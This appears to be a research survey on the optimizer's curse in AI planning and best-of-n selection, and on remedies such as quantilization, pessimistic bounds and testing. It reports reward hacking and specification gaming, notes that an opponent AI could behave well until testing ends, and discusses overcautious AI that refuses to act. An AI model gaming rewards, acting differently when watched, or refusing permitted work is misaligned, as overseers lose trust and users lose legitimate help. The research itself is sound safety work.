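| Precision | Share of failures due to scoring, DINO-WM | Solved by a search that starts from demonstrations, DINO-WM | The same search, JEPA-WM | Solved by averaging |
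|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 85 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 85 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 86 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 67 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 1 | 53 |

With the same robot, tasks and search, rounding alone turned search failures into scoring failures. Near the crossover, the difference between searching and averaging could be due to chance, but at the extremes it is very large. The researchers used a rule fixed beforehand to choose between the two methods for each model and level of precision. This solved 678 of the 960 tasks, compared with 530 for always averaging and 517 for always searching. They acknowledge that comparing success rates on development tasks would have led to the same choices, so the diagnosis is useful for explaining the failures.

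In RoboCasa, researchers found a cost formula that ranked demonstrations better, but searching with it did not solve more tasks. The original formula gave a successful demonstration a lower predicted cost than a failed one 55% of the time. A new formula, based on how much a plan changes the scene compared with standing still, raised this to 77%. But when the planner used the new formula on the 90 main tasks, it solved 74 instead of 75 with one model and 80, as before, with the other. The search had found new sequences that the new formula rated above the known solution but that still failed.

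Training the models on demonstrations from the kitchen worked better, raising successes from 75 to 82 with one model and from 80 to 84 with the other. Of the 14 remaining failures, 13 were scoring failures.

### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection is a simpler kind of search that works with language models. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this needs no extra training, but that a larger n makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

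Quality can therefore fall once n passes a certain point, which researchers call over-optimization. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens as n grows.

Recent experiments show that the turning point can come very early or not at all. Gui and colleagues, who found that the highest-scoring programs can be worse than random ones, also tracked how the share of correct answers changed with n. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems for the mathematics test, and the programming test had 32 answers to each problem.

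| Reward model and task | n with the most correct answers | Change from there to the largest n |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, mathematics | 256, the largest tested | none |
| Tulu, mathematics | 64 | −0.5 points, within chance |
| Tulu, mathematics, without seeing the question | 4 | −6.0 points |
| Eurus, programming | 2 | −5.9 points |
| Nemotron, programming | 1 | −7.6 points |

With Nemotron, a 340-billion-parameter reward model, any selection made the programs worse, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

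The third row of the table suggests that a small change in the input can expose a flaw. Tulu's scores became much less useful when it saw the answers without the questions. But when the researchers masked the question and kept the usual format, the decline after the peak was only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. They therefore suspect that the change of format, as well as the missing question, made the scores less useful.

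These declines are exceptions. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the mathematics results showed a statistically supported decline up to 256 answers. Gui and colleagues used one half of the data to predict where a limit on n would help in the other half. A test that used only the top eighth of the scores had an AUROC of 0.983. An ordinary accuracy test, which measures how often a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, did almost as well, at 0.972. In the six combinations of model and task where the top scores were misleading, limiting n raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always picking the best of 32.

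Both of these tests require someone to check a sample of answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a warning sign that needs only the scores. It models selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones, and estimates the risk that an incorrect answer will be selected. The method is meant for reward models whose scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Without that separation, scores alone may be of little use. Gui and colleagues found that a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, predicted trouble no better than guessing.

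### Do agents know when they will fail?

Dearnaley's argument that capable AI will correct the curse depends on the assumption that an agent can tell how far to trust its own plans. Experiments with language-model agents give limited support for this assumption.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. Other agents built on the same models estimated the chance that the work would succeed, some after looking at the existing code before the work began and others after reviewing the finished solution.

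| Model | Actual success rate | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Here the AUROC is the probability that a successful attempt received a higher prediction than a failed one. Seeing the solution did not help the agents tell good work from bad, and may have made them worse at it, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. Another agent saw the finished code, found it plausible and gave it an 82% chance, but the code failed.

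Agents that watched the work in progress became less confident as it went on, but their confidence fell about as much for successes as for failures. Using several models was no safeguard either. In 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

When Kaddour and colleagues told agents to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the code was correct, the share of failed attempts that were given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. But the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions about equally for good and bad code. Rescaling that model's original predictions to fit the actual success rate removed almost all of their average error. Like shrinkage when all estimates are equally noisy, such a correction can remove the disappointment without improving the choice.

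This overconfidence matters because correcting the optimizer's curse requires an accurate error model, which these agents lacked. It is not itself an example of the curse, because the agents were judging one solution rather than picking the best of many.

More capable AI models may be better at estimating their own errors. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models predicted their success at command-line tasks before starting. All of them were overconfident. The frontier model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, by 38. On a harder benchmark, the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell by more, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

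Training can help too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested this with a small language model playing text-based games. At every step, the model stated its chance of succeeding in the game, and the training rewarded estimates that matched the outcome. In a game of household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that success was rare.

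The agent also got better at predicting, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It did not get detectably better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task, although in a second game it showed some improvement early on. A planner that compares several ways of reaching one goal needs this second skill. Hathidara also found that among the steps with the highest stated confidence, which are the ones an optimizer chooses from, higher confidence did not reliably mean a better chance of success.

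### What more capable planners might change

The robot planners and reward models in these experiments used raw estimates, with no shrinkage and no model of where their predictions were unreliable. The results therefore show what happens when an agent ignores the curse. A planner that discounted unfamiliar plans might do much better on Metaworld, where a good plan was usually available.

An advanced planner might also learn from its failures, which the robot planners could not do. In most of the tests, the robot carried out one plan per task without replanning, and its model never learned from the result. Replanning during the task raised successes on 65 PushT tasks only from 47 to 50, but the main problem there was search rather than scoring. The experiments therefore do not show how well feedback corrects scoring errors.

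A more capable planner would probably also attempt longer plans. When Jia and colleagues moved the PushT goal twice as far away, scoring failures with DINO-WM rose from three of 20 failures to 13 of 25. With JEPA-WM, only one of 19 failures at the longer distance was a scoring failure. A better model can thus keep its errors small over a longer plan, but nobody has measured whether accuracy improves faster than plans lengthen.

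The robot experiments also don't test a wrong goal. On Metaworld, the cost formula identified success well once the real outcome was known, so more accurate predictions would have solved most of the problem. The reward models come closer, since their scores are a proxy for correctness, but they were used to select from at most 256 answers, which a language model had written and which weren't designed to fool them.

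Finally, the robot experiments, like the tests of reward models, count all failures equally, so they cannot show whether a stronger search would also find the rare plans that do serious damage.

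## How can a planner guard against errors it cannot list?

A planner that does not know where its errors are can still limit the harm they do. It can judge plans by a pessimistic estimate, choose at random among plans that people already trust, or test a plan before committing to it. Each remedy still requires some knowledge, such as which estimates are unreliable or how often trusted plans go wrong.

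### Choosing by a pessimistic estimate

Dearnaley proposes that an agent rank each option by a lower confidence bound, a value the option will very probably exceed. The bound becomes stricter as the agent considers more options. With 500,000 goals whose errors are unrelated, his rough rule sets the confidence level at 99.9999%. If the errors are normally distributed, this means subtracting about 4.75 standard deviations from the mean.

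He illustrates the idea with a gamble. Option A is reliably worth 1. Option B has a 1% chance of being worth −1,000,000,000 and otherwise pays 10,000,002. Dearnaley gives B a mean of about 2, so an agent that maximizes the mean would choose it. But the mean is actually

0.01 × (−1,000,000,000) + 0.99 × 10,000,002 ≈ −100,000,

so this agent would choose A without any special caution. To get the mean he intended, B has to pay about 10,101,012.

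The corrected gamble does support Dearnaley's argument. B is now worth 1.9 on average, slightly more than A. But if the chance of disaster is 1.0000001% instead of 1%, a difference of one in a billion, B's mean falls to 0.9 and A is better. No agent knows such a probability that precisely. At 99.9% confidence, B's lower bound is −1,000,000,000, so his agent chooses A in both cases.

This rule differs from Smith and Winkler's, which ranks options by posterior mean. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, the posterior mean already discounts each option as much as the evidence justifies, and any further discount lowers the average result. If B's possible payoff were a trillion, its mean would be about 990 billion, but the lower-bound rule would still choose A. The rule offers some protection against a wrong error model, but it can mean giving up an option with a much higher posterior mean.

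A lower bound may also fail to improve the planner's choice, because it helps only if the planner knows which estimates to distrust. In the earlier example of a million plans, 1% had errors ten times as large as the planner believed. This planner considers all its estimates equally uncertain, so a lower bound subtracts the same amount from each. The planner therefore picks the same plan as before, which is worth 0.4 on average.

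### Using unfamiliarity as a warning

An agent can get some of this knowledge by measuring how unusual an option is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this with best-of-n selection. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal description of typical answers. The network does this poorly for unusual answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. The training didn't require knowing which answers were correct.

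The table shows the percentage of correct choices when a language model wrote 512 answers to each problem.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer answers, so the penalty prevented most of the decline. The network had trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. Similarly, the robots did better by averaging demonstrations than by trusting a poor world model.

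The method works if unusual answers tend to be bad, which is plausible for school mathematics. But it would also penalize an excellent plan that nobody had thought of before, and it offers no protection against a bad plan that looks ordinary. It also depends on how "unusual" is measured. When Yu and colleagues measured unfamiliarity with the features of a random network instead of the reward model's own, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never rose above 74.9%.

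Khattar, Liu and colleagues found in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) that some dangerous plans look safe to the planner. A simulated robot had to complete tasks under safety constraints, such as not touching a person's hand. Its usual policy suggested up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors scored them for safety and progress. In one test, the researchers chose the sequence with the best progress score among those the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

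No filter that uses only the faulty predictions can catch these errors. Even so, searching 75 candidates instead of one lowered the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1% across all 60 tasks. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed about four fifths of the safety gain from searching more.

### Choosing the plan with the most room for error

Ben-Haim recommends robust satisficing, which does not require a full set of probabilities. The agent first sets a minimum acceptable value, v. It then picks the plan that can withstand the largest error and still reach that minimum. If plan i has an estimate of V(i) and a typical error size of s(i), its robustness is

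[V(i) − v] / s(i).

In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, the best-looking good action has an estimate of about $12 and a typical error of $2, while the best-looking bad one has an estimate of $96 and a typical error of $100. If the agent needs at least $5, the good action has a robustness of 3.5 and the bad one 0.91, so the agent picks the good one. If it needs $11, the figures are 0.5 and 0.85, so it picks the bad one, which is actually worth −$20. An agent that demands more than about $10.30 therefore loses the protection.

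Ben-Haim shows that the most robust plan is also the one most likely to reach the minimum if the error distributions all have the same shape and each estimate is the mean of the plan's possible true values. The agent needs to know only the relative sizes of its errors, not their overall size or the shape of their distributions. However, raw estimates of selected options are too high, so the agent would first have to apply shrinkage, which needs the prior that the method was supposed to avoid.

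*A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* criticizes the theory behind Ben-Haim's method for being local. The calculation starts from the estimate and works outward, so it provides little protection if the estimate is very far from the truth. For example, the planner with the million plans believes that all its errors are the same size, so the plan with the highest estimate also has the highest robustness.

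### Preparing for the worst model

An agent that cannot settle on one error model can keep several, without assigning them probabilities, and judge each plan by the model under which that plan does worst. Suppose the planner with the million plans considers two models. In one, all its errors have a standard deviation of 1. In the other, an unknown 1% of plans have errors ten times as large. Under the worst-case rule, the planner chooses a plan with an estimate of about 4.3. If the hidden group exists, that plan is worth 1.9 on average instead of 0.4. If it does not, the plan is worth about 2.15, less than the 3.4 the planner could have had.

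Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that uses this kind of worst-case reasoning. Its hypotheses can be incomplete descriptions, such as "at least 90% of these estimates are reliable", which leave the rest of the world unspecified. This eases the problem of realizability, because an incomplete description can be true even if the agent could never store a complete one. But the agent still gets no guarantee if all its descriptions are false.

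According to *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, anyone who prefers a worst-case rule must have a reason, such as a danger to which the usual average gives too little weight. An agent could instead build that reason into its probabilities and weigh the danger against possible benefits. A worst-case rule cannot weigh the two, and may sacrifice any amount of ordinary value for a tiny improvement in the worst case.

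One reader replied that this argument may fail against an opponent, and gave the example of a vehicle crossing a minefield. If an enemy has one mine to place on one of three roads and can predict which road the vehicle will take, the vehicle will hit the mine every time. If the driver picks a road at random, the chance of hitting the mine is one in three wherever it is, and the driver doesn't need to know anything about the enemy's plans.

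### Picking at random from the best trusted plans

Quantilization also uses randomness to limit harm. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed it as an alternative to maximizing. The agent starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between imitating a human and maximizing.

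The method limits harm for a simple reason. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under quantilization. Discarding everything outside the top fraction makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a would do, with h(a) ≥ 0. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

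expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

With q = 0.01, the expected harm from quantilization is at most a hundred times that of trusted behaviour. If trusted behaviour leads to disaster once in a million decisions, quantilization does so at most once in 10,000. Nobody has to know which actions are disastrous or why the agent overrates them, so the limit holds even if an opponent has chosen the errors.

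The limit is useful only if trusted behaviour is very safe. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans is disastrous, and the disastrous plans all have higher estimates than any good plan. An agent that maximizes over a million plans will almost certainly choose a disastrous one. Quantilization with q = 0.01 reduces the chance to 10%, which is far better but still unacceptable for most purposes.

Quantilization also gives up some of the benefit of searching. In the earlier example where true values and normal errors both have a standard deviation of 1, quantilizing with q = 0.01 yields 1.88 on average, while picking the best-looking of a million options yields 3.44. But with Student-t errors, quantilizing yields about 0.6 and picking the best-looking option yields 0.03. An agent that does not know whether its errors are heavy-tailed can therefore avoid the lowest of these four results by quantilizing.

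### When quantilization fails

The bound applies only to harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when plans can also be much better than they look. Suppose that 0.5% of trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another 0.5% have a hidden harm of 1,000, so the hidden effects cancel out on average. If the agent overrates the harmful actions and underrates the beneficial ones, quantilization with q = 0.01 can keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, for an average hidden loss of 500. Designers would not have expected this loss if they knew only that trusted actions do no harm on balance.

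Carey proves that quantilization offers the best guarantee if plans can be far worse than they look but not far better. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden losses do, either maximizing or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this last case as the most realistic one for a fully autonomous AI, because its actions could have far-reaching effects that nobody foresees.

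Carey also tested quantilization in three simple games with flawed scoring rules. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned, so an agent that maximized the score fell over. Quantilization beat maximizing in all three games. It clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theory guaranteed its performance. The agents had learned to copy human play only approximately, which the guarantee does not allow for.

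A gentler form of random selection helped the simulated robots a little. Khattar and colleagues chose movements at random but strongly favoured those with high scores, rather than always taking the best-scoring ones. When the simulator made the arm respond too weakly, this raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. These figures are for the best of four settings, so they probably overstate the benefit, and the best setting differed between types of error.

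Long tasks weaken the guarantee. If an agent chooses each of ten steps from the top half of trusted actions, the resulting sequence can be 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The agent could instead apply the method once to whole plans, but it would need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

The agent might also hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizing agent is unlikely to do this if trusted people would hardly ever do it. If they would do it once in a million decisions, an agent with q = 0.01 would do it at most once in 10,000 on average. Over 10,000 decisions, though, the chance of doing so at least once could reach 63%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

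Designers will also be tempted to make q smaller, because the mathematics that limits harm also limits rare benefits. If people would think of a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, an agent with q = 0.01 will find it at most once in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.

### Testing before committing

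In Dearnaley's gamble, the best response is to find out more about B. He distinguishes a real lottery, which no research could improve, from uncertainty between two theories about B, one of which implies that B is deadly. If the agent could learn for free which theory is true, it would take B only when B was safe, and its expected result would rise from 1.9 to about 10 million. An agent that ranks options by posterior mean has the same reason to investigate, so it needs no special rule.

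The test itself has to be safe. Dearnaley imagines an agent that has never seen lava but notices that it glows and gives off heat like a fire. The agent throws in a twig instead of stepping into the lava. To do this, the agent needs enough general knowledge to guess what might go wrong and find a safer way to check.

An imperfect test can still be valuable. If a test catches 90% of disasters and never raises a false alarm, passing it lowers B's chance of disaster from 1% to about 0.1% and raises B's mean to about 9.1 million. This calculation assumes that the agent knows how reliable the test is. If the test rests on the same mistaken assumption as the plan, passing it is little evidence that the plan is safe.

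A small trial can also miss harms that appear only at full scale. *Embedded Agency* points out that an opponent has a reason to behave well until testing is over. Errors that only a powerful search can find may likewise stay hidden while the search is weak.

### Designing a policy that can pass a test

Testing a policy on fresh data can show that it is no improvement, but by then the designers have put their effort into the wrong policy. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) therefore account for the later test when they choose the policy, balancing its expected gain against its expected z-score (the gain divided by the standard error of the later estimate). The test uses inverse probability weighting, so less of the data is relevant to a policy that differs greatly from past practice.

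Suppose a hospital has given a drug to a random half of 200 patients. The drug raises the health score of any patient who takes it by 1. Apart from this effect, scores have a standard deviation of 1 among the 100 "steady" patients and 10 among the 100 "variable" patients. If the hospital measures each score relative to its group's average, the two policies compare as follows.

| New policy | Average gain per patient | Standard error | Expected z-score |
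|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Drug for all steady patients, no change for the others | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |

A common standard requires a z-score of about 2. Giving everyone the drug is better, but the hospital probably could not show that it works. The cautious policy gives up half the gain but will almost certainly meet the standard.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to past practice, and that any further gain makes success in the test less certain. The method needs predictions of how much each option would help and how much results would vary. If these are wrong, the chosen policy may be useless, but the separate test will probably reveal this. The test cannot evaluate actions that nobody has taken, and it measures average results, so it can miss rare harms. Even if none of the 200 patients suffered a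 catastrophic side effect, the true rate could easily be 1%.

### Can too much caution prevent all action?

Yudkowsky's main objection to cautious AI is that making it cautious enough to be safe might stop it from ever acting. *Safe but useless* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares such an AI to scissors with blades wrapped in foam rubber, which are safe but can't cut paper, and gives a rock as the ideal model of a safe but useless agent.

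Lower-bound rules are especially vulnerable to this objection. At 99.9999% confidence, an agent rejects any plan with more than a one in a million chance of disaster, and it can nearly always imagine a disaster for a truly new plan. Inaction is not necessarily safe either. A doctor who refuses every treatment with an uncertain outcome will lose patients whom an ordinary doctor would have saved. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two extremes: avoiding all action, which leaves predictions with no practical use, and aggressively maximizing expected value. An agent can avoid the first extreme by being as pessimistic about inaction as it is about its plans.

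Dearnaley replies that the range of safe options grows as the agent learns. He compares it to the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers reasonable at a given time. When the agent finds a promising plan outside its safe range, it works out which uncertainties matter and looks for a way to resolve them safely and with few resources.

This is convincing where the agent can understand why a plan is safe. An engineer can approve a new bridge without building thousands of copies, because she can test the steel and calculate the loads. A track record alone widens the range very slowly. To be 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in a million uses, an agent would need about three million uses without a disaster. If the agent's target is wrong, learning may also widen the range to include plans that people would never accept.

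*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes another way to keep a cautious agent from doing nothing. Its idealized agent judges policies by the worst case over a set of world models, and can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. Given an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented event. Its designers don't need to specify which events they fear. Cohen also proves that the agent asks for help less and less often and that its results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, but does not prove that they will become better.

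Dearnaley accepts that a very cautious AI with too little data might do nothing, or ask its designers to switch it off. He says the designers should then give it more data rather than make it less cautious. Yudkowsky imagines frustrated programmers bypassing the caution instead. So they disagree partly about how patient people will be with an AI that keeps refusing to act.
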